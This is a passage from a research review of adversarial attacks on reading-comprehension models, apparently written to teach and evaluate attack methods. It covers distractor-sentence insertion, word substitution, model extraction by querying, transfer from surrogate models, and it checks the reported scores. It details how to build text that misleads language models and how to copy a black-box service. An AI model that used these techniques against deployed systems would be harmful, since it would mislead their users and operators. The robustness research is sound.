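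The attack starts by replacing pronouns in the passage with the names they refer to, so that the program can edit each sentence by itself. It then finds the sentence that contains the answer and lists its keywords, which are the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that also occur in the question. Words of the answer itself are off limits. The importance of a keyword *w* is

I(w) = P(a | p, q) − P(a | p with w masked, q)

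where P(a | p, q) is the probability that the target gives to the correct answer *a*, given the passage *p* and the question *q*. If masking "investigated" lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.55, the importance of the word is 0.35.

TASA works through the keywords in order of importance and replaces them with synonyms. "Tesla investigated" might become "Tesla looked into". It scores each edited passage p′ by how far the probability of the correct answer has fallen:

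E = P(a | p, q) − P(a | p′, q)

The attack keeps the five best versions at each step and stops when all five have lowered the probability by at least 0.2 or when it has changed five words. A separate model then discards versions in which the question no longer seems to have an answer, and another check discards those that read badly or stray too far from the original meaning.

TASA builds the distracting sentence from a copy of the original answer sentence. This time it keeps the keywords and changes the other names and nouns, so "Tesla investigated" might become "Charlie investigated". It also replaces the answer with a random one of the same type, then adds the sentence to the end of the passage. The search again keeps the five versions with the highest E and samples 20 replacements for each word, so changing one word can take up to 100 queries.

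Cao and colleagues attacked BERT-base and SpanBERT-large, a larger relative of BERT that learned to predict whole spans of missing text. On SQuAD, BERT's exact match fell from 80.9 to 40.1 and SpanBERT's from 88.3 to 54.2. The table gives F1 on all five of their datasets, in order of passage length:

| Dataset | Average passage length (tokens) | BERT, clean | BERT, attacked | SpanBERT, clean | SpanBERT, attacked |
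|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 137 | 88.2 | 50.9 | 94.0 | 65.5 |
| Natural Questions | 153 | 79.3 | 55.3 | 83.1 | 64.8 |
| HotpotQA | 232 | 75.7 | 39.1 | 81.6 | 60.5 |
| NewsQA | 599 | 65.6 | 53.5 | 73.8 | 64.9 |
| TriviaQA | 784 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 74.4 | 70.0 |

Outside SQuAD, BERT lost between 11.2 and 36.6 points and SpanBERT between 4.4 and 21.1. Both lost least on NewsQA and TriviaQA, which have by far the longest passages. Cao and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to this length, because a few changed words and one extra sentence make up only a small part of a long text.

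Another possible reason is that a long passage may mention the answer several times, while TASA rewords only one sentence. The 384-token limit on BERT's input may also have contributed, because the model could not read an average NewsQA passage in one piece. The distracting sentence comes at the end of the passage, so BERT would often have processed it separately from the sentence with the right answer, if at all.

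The rewording and the distracting sentence in TASA both help lower F1. On SQuAD, BERT's F1 was 50.9 under the full attack, 67.7 when Cao and colleagues left out the distracting sentence, and 70.9 when they left out the rewording. For about half of the questions, only one of the two changes was possible, for example because the question and the answer sentence had no keywords in common. Where TASA could make both changes, BERT's F1 was 33.0.

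Ranking the keywords added little to the attack. Editing them in random order raised BERT's F1 only from 50.9 to 52.3, so an attacker with a limited number of queries could skip the ranking. The attacker would still need the probabilities to choose among the edited versions.

Cao and colleagues conclude that TASA fools models better than AddSent, for which they report an F1 of 64.6 on BERT. That figure covers 3,560 examples, the size of the released AddSent file with its clean passages included, so it probably makes AddSent look weaker than it is. The two other studies report AddSent scores of 52.6 and 53.2, only about two points above TASA's 50.9. Because they used 1,000 questions and other copies of BERT, that gap is too small to show which attack is stronger. TASA is more practical because it needs no crowdworkers, but rewording the answer sentence can change the correct answer, a risk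 that pure insertion avoids.

### QA-Attack: changing words without inserting any

*Deceiving question-answering models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents QA-Attack, which replaces about five words anywhere in the passage instead of inserting adversarial text. It is one of the more recent attacks on the same datasets and is also measured by exact match and F1.

The attack scores every word of the passage in two ways. The first score comes from attention weights, numbers inside a model that control how much it draws on each word while processing the others. Li and colleagues take these from T5, a Google language model that writes its answers instead of pointing to a span. The second score is the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer when the attacker deletes the word:

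I(w) = log P(a | p, q) − log P(a | p without w, q)

QA-Attack puts the two scores on the same scale, adds them and picks the five words with the highest totals. It masks each of these words and uses a separate BERT model to predict two likely replacements for each. Of the altered passages that change the answer, it keeps the one that shifts the target's raw scores most. Deleting each word in turn takes one query per word, so an average SQuAD passage needs about 150 queries in total.

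The results look devastating:

| Target, on SQuAD 1.1 | Clean F1 | F1 after attack | Exact match after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 88.9 | 4.67 | 5.68 |
| BERT-base | 88.5 | 6.42 | 13.31 |
| LongT5 | 89.5 | 7.38 | 18.78 |

By these figures, substituting five words lowers scores about as much as AddAny does with thousands of queries. QA-Attack also produces the lowest scores of the eight attacks compared on all three models.

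However, exact match is higher than F1 in every row, which is practically impossible under the standard SQuAD rules because an exact match also earns full F1. Mislabelled columns might explain these rows, since another table in the same paper lists 4.67 and 6.42 as exact match, but swapping the labels would create the same problem elsewhere. On SQuAD 2.0, for example, BERT's reported F1 is 22.18 and its exact match is 21.5, so a swap would put exact match above F1.

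The scores on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. A one-word answer is either right or wrong, so F1 and exact match should be equal, but Li and colleagues report an F1 of 18.39 and an exact match of 6.51 for BERT. They also report that TASA lowers BERT's F1 on SQuAD to 15.27, whereas Cao and colleagues, who developed TASA, measured 50.9 on the same type of model. Li and colleagues' scoring evidently differs from the official script. Their figures may still show which attack did best within their experiments, but they cannot be compared with F1 scores from elsewhere.

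Some of the substitutions change facts, because BERT proposes words that fit the gap whether or not they are true. The paper's 2024 preprint, *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, includes a passage about the Normans and the question of who ruled the Duchy of Normandy. The original passage says the duchy became a strong principality under Richard I. QA-Attack changed "Richard I" to "William I", and the model's answer changed from "The French crown" to "William I of Normandy". A careful reader of the edited passage might well give the same answer. Arguably the model did better after the attack, since the original passage names Richard I as the ruler, not the French crown. The attack also changed "founded" to "invaded" in the passage's statement about the Normans and the Kingdom of Sicily.

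### One attack, several labels

Researchers classify the same attack differently. Jia and Liang note that AddAny needs much more access to the model than AddSent but less than a gradient-based attack. Zhang and colleagues classify all of Jia and Liang's attacks as black-box, including those that add arbitrary strings of words, because the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Nizar and Kobren call AddAny a white-box attack, even though they define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, which AddAny never uses. They seem to reason that a black-box target would return only its answer, without probabilities.

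*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020), a survey, classifies attacks inconsistently. It labels Jia and Liang's work "White-box and Black-box" and singles out AddOneSent as the black-box part, but a few pages later it lists another group's attack as black-box even though that attack follows AddAny's strategy.

More recent attacks are also hard to classify as black-box or white-box. Cao and colleagues write that TASA relies solely on the target's "final output", but both of its formulas use the probability of the correct answer, so someone who could see only the answer could not run it. Li and colleagues recommend QA-Attack for "semi-black-box and gray-box" research, but the right label may depend on the target. QA-Attack takes its attention weights from a different model when it attacks BERT, but when it attacks T5, the weights appear to come from the same question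 answering version of T5 that is under attack. Zhang and colleagues class attacks that read the target's attention weights as white-box.

Wang and colleagues use "blackbox" in yet another sense, for their transfer attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker observes from the target | Queries per question | Labels in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | Nothing | 0 | Black-box |
| RARQ | Its answer on the original passage | 1 | None |
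| AddSent | Final answers | Up to 5 | Black-box |
| QA-Attack | Probabilities, and apparently attention weights if the target is T5 | About 150 on SQuAD | Semi-black-box, gray-box |
| TASA | Probability of the correct answer | Up to 100 for each word changed in the distracting sentence | Black-box |
| AddAny | Probabilities over answers | Up to about 5,600 | Black-box, white-box |

The query counts for QA-Attack, TASA and AddAny are estimates from the published settings, since the attacks stop at different points on different questions.

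"Black-box attack on BiDAF" could mean an F1 of 45.7, 34.3 or 4.8, so authors should also state what the attacker observed and the average and maximum number of queries per question. They should also say whether the attacker knew the correct answer, which AddSent, AddAny and TASA all use to judge which text works best. Someone who can read the passage and the question can supply the answer without much difficulty, but these attacks can't be used on questions that nobody has answered yet.

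## Black-box attacks carried over from another model

AddAny cut BERT's F1 to 5.9, but it read BERT's probabilities thousands of times for a single question. Few outsiders could do that to a commercial service. A transfer attack avoids this by running the whole search on a surrogate model and giving the target only the finished text. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, uses a strict definition in which the attacker sends the target no queries while building the attack.

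The search fits the text to the surrogate, so the text usually does less damage to the target than a direct attack would. The difference varies widely between attacks.

### Measuring the loss

Let C be the target's clean F1, D its F1 when the attacker runs the attack on it directly, and T its F1 under text built on a surrogate. The share of the damage that survives the move is

retained drop = (C − T) / (C − D)

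A value of 1 means the transferred text lowers the target's score as much as a direct attack does, and 0 means it doesn't lower the score at all. All three scores are measured on the target, not the surrogate.

The ratio should be reported with the F1 scores, because a weak direct attack makes the denominator small, and even a weak transferred attack can then have a high retained drop. The ratio can also exceed 1 if the transferred text works better than the direct attack. Calculating it requires a direct attack on the same target, which researchers often haven't run.

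*MathAttack* (2023), which alters maths problems given to language models, uses a different measure, the transfer success rate. This is the proportion of the altered problems fooling model A that also fool model B. Because B is not attacked directly, the rate cannot show how much worse B might do under a direct attack. B's ordinary mistakes can also inflate the rate, unless it excludes problems that B got wrong in their original form. In *MathAttack*'s tests, the rate rose as the gap in ability between the two models widened, perhaps partly because weaker models make more ordinary mistakes.

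### Copying BERT from its answers

Nizar and Kobren treated a BERT-base model as a service that returns only an answer. They first copied it, a technique known as model extraction, by sending it invented questions and training a second BERT-base model to give the same answers. This took as many queries as SQuAD has training questions, which is tens of thousands. They then used the copy to build the attack text, which required no further queries to the target.

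Two copies of the target model were trained on nonsense questions. For the WIKI copy, each passage was a real Wikipedia paragraph, and each question was a jumble of words from it with a question word in front and a question mark at the end. For the RANDOM copy, the passages were random words too. One RANDOM question was "Where performance 04: drama. large looked?", with the recorded answer "Republic". On real SQuAD questions, the WIKI copy reached a clean F1 of 83.6 and the RANDOM copy 75.8, against 89.9 for the target. These scores are surprisingly high for models trained on nonsense, though both copies started from the same pretrained BERT as the target. An attacker who guessed the wrong architecture would probably do worse.

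Nizar and Kobren then ran AddAny on each copy, once with its usual stopping rule and once with their stricter version, AddAny-kBest, which continues until all of the *k* best answers have an F1 of 0. They tried the resulting text on the target:

| Copy and attack | Copy's F1 under attack | Target's F1 under the same text | Retained drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI, AddAny | 9.7 | 68.3 | 26% |
| WIKI, AddAny-kBest | 10.9 | 42.4 | 57% |
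| RANDOM, AddAny | 3.7 | 76.1 | 16% |
| RANDOM, AddAny-kBest | 3.6 | 52.2 | 45% |

The direct attack lowers the target's F1 by 84.0 points, from 89.9 to 5.9. Ordinary AddAny on the WIKI copy lowers it by 21.6 points, or 26% of the direct drop, and AddAny-kBest lowers it by 47.5 points, or 57%. Nizar and Kobren did not run AddAny-kBest directly on the target, so all four ratios use the direct drop from ordinary AddAny. This probably matters little, since the two versions left each copy at nearly the same F1.

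The copy's score under attack is a poor predictor of how much the attack will harm the target. The RANDOM copy scored lower under attack than the better copy, with an F1 below 4, but the text built on it did less damage to the target.

Attacks that take much less work than extraction can be more effective. AddOneSent, which uses no model, lowered this target's score to 56.5, and AddSent lowered it to 53.2. Ordinary AddAny, run on a copy of BERT, lowered it less than AddOneSent did. AddAny-kBest did beat AddSent, by 10.8 points with the WIKI copy but by only 1.0 with the RANDOM copy.

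A model that can return "no answer" is harder to copy. On SQuAD 2.0, where about a third of the questions have no answer in the passage, the target returned "no answer" to most of the nonsense questions. The WIKI copy trained on those outputs reached an F1 of only 57.9.

### Why the stricter rule carries over better

Ordinary AddAny can stop when the wrong answer leads the right one by only a small margin *m* on the copy. The target model is slightly different, so the margin there is *m* + *e*, where *e* is positive on some questions and negative on others. When *m* is close to zero, almost any negative *e* puts the right answer back ahead.

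For example, suppose the copy gives "Jeff Dean" a raw score of 6.1 and "John Elway" 6.0, and the target scores "John Elway" half a point higher. The attack works on the copy but fails on the target. AddAny-kBest would have kept searching until "John Elway", and every span sharing a word with it, had dropped out of the *k* best. If that lowered the copy's score for "John Elway" to 4.0, the attack would still work on a target that scored it half a point higher. The constant κ in T3 has a similar purpose.

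The figures fit this explanation. The stricter rule made almost no difference to either copy, but it lowered the target's F1 by a further 25.9 points with the WIKI copy and 23.9 with the RANDOM copy. The extra searching requires only computing time from the attacker, because every query goes to the copy. The experiment does not show whether the *k*-best condition itself matters. Ordinary AddAny might do just as well if it were left running for a fixed number of steps after its first success, but Nizar and Kobren do not report such a run.

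### Combining the copy with AddSent

Taking the lower score for each question from AddAny-kBest (on the WIKI copy) and AddSent reduces the target's F1 to 31.9, a drop 69% as large as the drop from the direct attack. To get this result, an attacker would have to query the target with both kinds of text and see which one worked.

Nizar and Kobren report that AddAny-kBest produced an F1 of 0 on 606 of the 1,000 questions and AddSent on 538. These must be counts of answers that did not match exactly, because 606 zeros would limit average F1 under AddAny-kBest to 39.4, and it was 42.4. On this reading, exact match was 39.4 under AddAny-kBest, 46.2 under AddSent and 26.0 under the two together.

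Combining the attacks helps so much because they are close to independent. BERT had missed 182 of the questions before any attack. Assuming it still missed those under attack, AddAny-kBest broke 424 of the other 818 and AddSent broke 356, with 222 broken by both. If the attacks were fully independent, both would have broken about 185. AddSent broke 134 of the 394 questions that AddAny-kBest had failed to break.

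The drop in F1 also varied with the kind of answer. Under AddAny-kBest, F1 fell from 89.0 to 19.2 on questions about places, and from 96.2 to 51.8 on questions about people's names and similar answers. The result for places is based on only about forty questions, or about 4% of the sample.

### T3 between BERT and BiDAF

Wang and colleagues tested T3's text on a second model with the same architecture and different parameters, and on a model with the other architecture. The table gives the target's F1, with the retained drop in brackets:

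| Text built on | BERT, position-targeted | BERT, answer-targeted | BiDAF, position-targeted | BiDAF, answer-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 33.2 | 47.3 | 17.6 | 23.6 |
| Same architecture | 36.4 (94%) | 49.0 (96%) | 22.5 (91%) | 24.1 (99%) |
| Other architecture | 57.6 (56%) | 55.9 (79%) | 34.5 (68%) | 34.2 (77%) |

T3's attacks do nearly as much damage to a second BERT as to the one they were built on. An attacker who can download the same kind of model and train it on the same kind of data therefore loses almost nothing by having no access to the target. Ordinary AddAny kept only 26% of its damage between two BERTs. T3 starts from a readable statement that resembles the question, which would distract most models, whereas AddAny's strings depend more on the quirks of the model that scored them. Nizar and Kobren's copy had also been trained on nonsense questions, so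 it probably resembled its target less.

Position-targeted T3 is stronger than answer-targeted T3 when run directly on the target model, but slightly weaker on both models when the attacks are transferred between BERT and BiDAF. The differences after transfer are small (1.7 and 0.3 points), but they make sense because the position-targeted attack can choose more of the words and so fit them more closely to the surrogate.

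Wang and colleagues stress that T3 beats AddSent when the text is transferred between models of the same architecture, but it loses across architectures. AddSent left BERT at 52.6 and BiDAF at 32.0, lower than any of the four cross-architecture scores, without using gradients or an autoencoder. However, AddSent tries up to five sentences on the target model and keeps the one that lowers its score most, while the transferred T3 text gets a single attempt. AddOneSent would be a fairer comparison, but Wang and colleagues did not run it.

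They also conclude that adversarial text transfers better from a stronger model to a weaker one, since text generated against BERT lowered BiDAF's F1 to 34.5, while text generated against BiDAF lowered BERT's to 57.6. Much of that gap existed before the attack, because BiDAF's clean F1 is 18 points lower. Measured by retained drop, position-targeted text transfers better from BERT to BiDAF (68%) than from BiDAF to BERT (56%), but answer-targeted text transfers slightly worse (77% against 79%). These mixed results are weak support for a general rule.

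### Jia and Liang's transfer matrix

Jia and Liang built AddSent and AddAny text against each of their four main models and scored every model on all of it. Each row below is the model that the attacker used, and each column is the model that answered the questions:

| Attack and surrogate | Match-LSTM single | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF single | BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent, Match-LSTM single | 27.3 (direct) | 33.4 (91%) | 40.3 (85%) | 39.1 (89%) |
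| AddSent, Match-LSTM ensemble | 31.6 (90%) | 29.4 (direct) | 40.2 (86%) | 38.7 (90%) |
| AddSent, BiDAF single | 32.7 (88%) | 34.8 (88%) | 34.3 (direct) | 37.4 (93%) |
| AddSent, BiDAF ensemble | 32.7 (88%) | 34.2 (90%) | 38.3 (90%) | 34.2 (direct) |
| AddAny, Match-LSTM single | 7.6 (direct) | 54.1 (33%) | 57.1 (26%) | 60.9 (25%) |
| AddAny, Match-LSTM ensemble | 44.9 (42%) | 11.7 (direct) | 50.4 (36%) | 54.8 (33%) |
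| AddAny, BiDAF single | 58.4 (20%) | 60.5 (23%) | 4.8 (direct) | 46.4 (43%) |
| AddAny, BiDAF ensemble | 48.8 (35%) | 51.1 (38%) | 25.0 (71%) | 2.7 (direct) |

AddSent keeps between 85% and 93% of its effect when its text is carried over to another model, while AddAny keeps between 20% and 43%, apart from one pair of models. AddAny text that lowers the single BiDAF model to 4.8 F1 lowers the single Match-LSTM only to 58.4, 13 points below its clean score. AddAny lowers Match-LSTM to 7.6 when the search runs on it directly, so the smaller drop doesn't mean Match-LSTM is more robust.

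AddSent's high figures should be read with caution because most of its effect does not come from the surrogate. AddOneSent, which picks a sentence at random, achieves 72–73% of AddSent's direct drop on each of the four models. The rest comes from choosing the worst sentence for a particular model, and only this part can be lost in transfer. On the single BiDAF model, choosing directly lowers the score by 11.4 points more than a random pick does, compared with 5.4 points when the single Match-LSTM is the surrogate and 7.4 when the BiDAF ensemble is. Over all twelve pairs, transfer keeps between 47% and 75% of the benefit of choosing, which still supports Jia and Liang's reading that a sentence that fools one model is more likely than average to fool another.

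In the same comparison, AddAny's transferred text did less damage than AddOneSent did to the same target in ten of the twelve pairs. The two exceptions are the transfers between the single BiDAF model and the BiDAF ensemble, and in one of those AddAny's advantage is half a point.

Ensembles make better surrogates than single models. AddAny text from the BiDAF ensemble lowered both Match-LSTM models' scores by over 9 points more than text from the single BiDAF model, and the Match-LSTM ensemble was 6 to 7 points better than the single Match-LSTM at attacking BiDAF. Text that has to fool several models at once can rely less on the peculiarities of any one of them. The 71% from the BiDAF ensemble to the single BiDAF model may be exceptional because the single model is one of the copies in the ensemble, in which case the search was already partly attacking it.

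In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and Xu (2026) combine several surrogate models for attacks on text and give them different weights, arguing that equal weights lead to weaker results. They still describe transferable attacks on text as underexplored.

### Triggers on models they were not built for

Wallace and colleagues built their SQuAD triggers on a BiDAF model and tried them on three others: QANet, which has a different architecture, a BiDAF that uses ELMo word representations, and a BiDAF that also reads words letter by letter ("Char" below). They then built new triggers on two BiDAF models at once. The figures are the percentage of questions for which the model gave exactly the attacker's answer:

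| Question type and text | BiDAF | QANet | ELMo | Char |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why, answer alone | 0.6 | 3.2 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
| Why, trigger | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who, answer alone | 13.8 | 14.5 | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| Who, trigger | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| Who, trigger from two models | 34.4 | 28.9 | 7.3 | 33.5 |
| When, answer alone | 28.6 | 19.2 | 26.5 | 7.7 |
| When, trigger | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
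| When, trigger from two models | 39.4 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 18.4 |
| Where, answer alone | 16.9 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Where, trigger | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| Where, trigger from two models | 42.9 | 14.4 | 30.7 | 8.4 |

Wallace and colleagues did not build triggers directly on the other three models, so these figures do not give a retained drop. The rows for the answer alone are the better comparison, and they show that some of the apparent transfer comes from the answer itself. The "when" trigger succeeds on 20.8% of QANet's answers, but putting only the date in front of the paragraph succeeds on 19.2%, so almost none of what the search added on BiDAF carried over to QANet.

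The "why" trigger, by contrast, fooled the ELMo model more often than BiDAF, the model it was built for (49.7% of questions against 31.6%). The target answer alone fooled the ELMo model on 12.9% of questions, but subtracting this still leaves a gain of 36.8 points, compared with 31.0 on BiDAF. Worse performance on "why" questions doesn't explain the difference either, since the ELMo model's clean exact match on them is 44.5 and BiDAF's is 32.3. The result shows that a model can be more vulnerable to an attack than the surrogate was, but it shouldn't be expected in general, because there are only 155 such questions and the other triggers show no such pattern.

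Triggers may transfer partly because models trained on SQuAD learn the same shortcut. When Wallace and colleagues reduced every question to its question word, the triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions on BiDAF, and on 96% of "why" questions. With only that word to go on, BiDAF chose the phrase that looked like the right type of answer. Any model that relies on answer type would be vulnerable to the same triggers.

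The triggers also contain words that help only on BiDAF. Building them on two models improved seven of the nine results on unseen models for "who", "when" and "where" questions, but weakened all of those triggers on BiDAF. For "why" questions, the search returned the same trigger as before. Every deletion of words also weakened the triggers on BiDAF, but some deletions raised their success rate on the ELMo model from 49.7% to 72.9% for "why" questions and from 30.7% to 51.3% for "where" questions. Wallace and colleagues found those deletions by querying the ELMo model, so the shortened triggers are no longer pure transfer attacks.

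### Front, middle or back

Wang and colleagues also inserted T3's text at different points in the passage and scored the second BERT model. These are its F1 scores:

| Text | Front | Middle | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3, word-level | 36.3 | 43.4 | 36.4 |
| T3, sentence-level | 47.0 | 56.7 | 52.0 |

The middle is the weakest position for both kinds of text, as it was on Yelp reviews. Wang and colleagues suggest that BERT attends more to the ends of a paragraph. Moving the word-level text to the middle lowers the retained drop from 94% to 82%, so an attacker who cannot control where the text goes can still cause most of the drop.

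The effect of placing text at the front rather than the back depends on the attack. Position makes no difference for the word-level text and a 5-point difference for the sentence-level text. Nizar and Kobren tried their strings in both places and found similar overall scores, though some strings worked only at the front and others only at the back. Position matters much more for triggers. Moving the "who" trigger from the front to the end cut its success on BiDAF from 34.4% to 13.5%.

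The sentence-level text also did slightly more harm to the second BERT than to the one it was built on. Placed at the end of the passage, it reduced exact match to 47.0 on the second model and 49.1 on the original. A two-point difference on 1,000 questions could easily be chance, but there is no sign that this more natural text was less effective on the second model.

### Evidence from newer models

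Attacks found on a weaker model can still work on a stronger one. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for irrelevant sentences that make DeepSeek V3, a fairly cheap language model, get maths problems wrong, then added the same sentences to problems for more advanced reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, a remark such as "cats sleep most of their lives" could triple the error rate, though the tripled rate may still be low if the model rarely made mistakes before. *MathAttack* had found the opposite pattern in 2023, when problems altered to fool smaller models did not fool larger ones.

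*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tests reading comprehension models on ordinary edits by Wikipedia users instead of attacks. It collects 234 SQuAD questions on which such edits caused trouble for BERT-type models, then gives them to newer models that played no part in the selection. The F1 of DeBERTa-large, one of the BERT-type models, fell from 92.5 to 78.5. GPT-4o's answers contained a reference answer 93.2% of the time with the original passages and 85.9% with the edited ones. The two measures differ, so the falls are not strictly comparable, but GPT-4o evidently shares some of the older models' weaknesses. Some of the fall may be due to edits that obscured the answer for people too. When people checked 210 edited SQuAD 2.0 examples that had fooled BERT-type models, they could still find the correct answer in only 86%.

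None of these studies compares transfer with a direct attack on the same recent model. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, do, but for images. In their experiment, one model answers a question about a picture, and a separate verifier model judges whether the answer is right. The attacker changes the pixels very slightly, without changing the answer, so that the verifier trusts wrong answers and doubts right ones. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the verifier gives a right answer a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The averages below cover twelve pairs of models, and the last column applies the retained-drop formula to AUROC:

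| Attacker's access to the verifier | AUROC | Share of the white-box drop |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | – |
| None (transfer from the answering model) | 0.571 | 23% |
| Final decisions | 0.601 | 15% |
| Scores | 0.480 | 48% |
| Gradients | 0.287 | 100% |

Transferred attacks are less than a quarter as effective as gradient-based attacks. On the same altered images, the answering model's own measure of confidence fell to about 0.05, so success on the surrogate again predicted success on the target poorly.

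An attacker who could query the verifier for its decisions did slightly worse than one who never queried it, though Khanmohammadi and colleagues regard these two levels of access as too close to rank. The transfer attacker had the advantage of knowing which answers were correct, and each yes-or-no decision gives a search little information. Access to the verifier's scores made a much bigger difference. The percentages should not be applied to SQuAD, because pixels allow tiny continuous changes that words do not, and AUROC measures a different kind of failure from F1.

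## Checking the attacked text and the questions counted

When an inserted sentence lowers a model's score, the model may have made a mistake, the sentence may have changed the right answer, or it may be so confusing that people get the question wrong too. The evaluation script does not distinguish these cases because it always compares the model's answer with the reference answers for the original passage. Researchers have to check the attacked text separately. They also have to choose which questions to average over, and that choice can change which attack looks stronger.

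### What the filters can miss

AddSent relies on crowdworkers to discard unsuitable sentences. To test this filter, Jia and Liang read 100 randomly chosen failures of the BiDAF ensemble and found one sentence that contradicted the correct answer. The program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which barely changed the meaning, and the crowdworkers had approved it. With one case in 100, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%. AddAny has no such filter, but Jia and Liang found no contradictions in 100 AddAny failures because its strings of words rarely form a statement.

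T3's automatic rule forbids the added text from using any word in the sentence that contains the correct answer, but two sentences can contradict each other without sharing a word. For example, the passage about the BBC series says Jonathan Powell suspended production, and the rule would allow "Trump cancelled Doctor Who", which gives a rival answer. The rule would also reject harmless sentences, such as AddSent's sentence about Jeff Dean, which shares the word "Bowl" with the sentence about John Elway.

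Some of the examples that Wang and colleagues print also break the rule. "We are non-consecutive defined by sammi proof system" shares "defined" and "proof" with the answer sentence, and "Teachers on their group group Donald Trump" shares "teachers". An exemption for small words like "a" would not cover these, so the program was evidently less strict than described.

### People as a control

A more direct check is to give people the attacked passages. Jia and Liang showed each one to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer, or a random one if all three differed. Wang and colleagues also used majority votes, on 100 questions. The table compares the fall in people's F1 with the fall in BiDAF's:

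| Attack | People, clean | People, attacked | Fall for people | Fall for BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | 92.6 | 89.2 | 3.4 | 29.8 |
| AddSent | 92.6 | 79.5 | 13.1 | 41.2 |
| T3, sentence-level | 91.0 | 81.8 | 9.2 | 36.6 |
| T3, word-level | 91.0 | 82.9 | 8.1 | 53.0 |

The fall of 13.1 points under AddSent looks worrying, but most of it probably comes from taking the worst result for each question. The sizes of the released files suggest that about 787 of the 1,000 questions had an inserted sentence, with 3.25 versions each on average. Suppose that the sentences had no effect on people, that each group of readers had a 92.6% chance of answering correctly, and that the groups made mistakes independently. Their worst-case score would then be

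0.787 × 0.926^3.25 + 0.213 × 0.926 ≈ 0.81

That is close to the 79.5 that Jia and Liang measured. In reality a hard question is hard for every group, so ordinary mistakes would lower the score somewhat less than this. The AddOneSent score is the better guide because it involves no such selection.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the same effect in attempts to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They recommend comparing any best-of-many attack with a baseline that gets the same number of attempts. For AddSent, the matching control would be to have several groups of people read the original passage and to keep the worst group's score for each question. Jia and Liang describe this experiment but do not report running it.

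Wang and colleagues say that T3 misleads people less than AddSent does, since people's scores fell by around 10% under T3 and 14% under AddSent. However, T3 adds one sentence per question, so AddOneSent is the fairer comparison, and scores fell by less than 4% under AddOneSent. On these figures, T3's text confused people more than AddOneSent's human-edited sentences did.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the fall in people's F1 to breaking ties at random. When they instead chose the tied answer closest to the correct one, F1 on the word-level text rose from 82.9 to 89.2. This rule is generous because it uses the correct answer to settle the vote. They do not report the clean score under the same rule, which could also have risen above 91.0. The attack may have caused some of the ties, since a sentence that splits readers between two answers produces more of them.

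### How much of a fall invalid examples could explain

Cao and colleagues showed raters an attacked passage, the question and the original answer, and asked whether the answer was true, false or impossible to determine. The test covered 150 SQuAD questions under each of three attacks on BERT: TASA, T3 and TextFooler. In this test, TextFooler replaced words throughout the passage.

These ratings put a limit on how misleading the F1 scores can be. Let D be the measured fall in F1 and *r* the share of invalid examples. An invalid example can account for at most 100 points of its own score, so

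fall due to valid examples ≥ D − 100r

| Attack on BERT | Answer preserved (%) | Fall in F1 | Most that invalid examples could explain | Least due to valid examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 79.9 | 10.1 | All of it | 0 |
| T3, as run by Cao and colleagues | 85.9 | 9.4 | All of it | 0 |
| TASA | 79.1 | 37.4 | 20.9 | 16.5 |

If the 150 questions are typical, at least 16.5 points of TASA's effect are therefore real. This minimum assumes that BERT answered every invalid example perfectly before the attack and scored zero afterwards. If invalid examples fooled BERT no more often than valid ones, they would explain only a fifth of the fall, or about 8 points. The other two attacks' effects are too small for the ratings to show whether BERT made more mistakes on valid examples. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, T3 lowered BERT's F1 by 55.4 points, so even if 14.1% of the examples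 were invalid, more than 41 points of that drop would remain.

These ratings may overstate the shares of invalid examples, because Cao and colleagues report no ratings for unaltered passages. Their rating form includes the question "When did Luther and his wife live?" with the answer "The Black Cloister". A rater might well mark a building as a wrong answer to a "when" question, regardless of how the attack changed the passage.

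### Human filters and automated judges

Some attacks produce far more invalid text than this. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had five people label each attacked example in a set of classification tasks, and kept only those where at least four agreed on the original label. This filtering reduced T3's success rate from 96.41% to 7.59% on QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

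The abstract's claim that around 90% of the attacked examples changed the meaning or misled people overstates the problem. An automatic filter had already removed 60–80% of the examples, mainly because they did not fool other models or changed too many words. Among the rest, people failed to agree on 30–40% and agreed on a different label for 20–30%. T3 also seems to have rewritten sentences here instead of adding them, which is more likely to change the original meaning.

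In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), people assessed 690 claims rewritten with 23 persuasion techniques. The study kept only the 15 techniques that preserved the correct label in more than 80% of cases, and these averaged 90.22%. Most of the remaining failures were ambiguous claims, and very few had flipped between true and false. By that standard, TASA and TextFooler would narrowly fail and T3 would pass. The cutoff is rough, though, because 30 claims per technique give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points near 80%.

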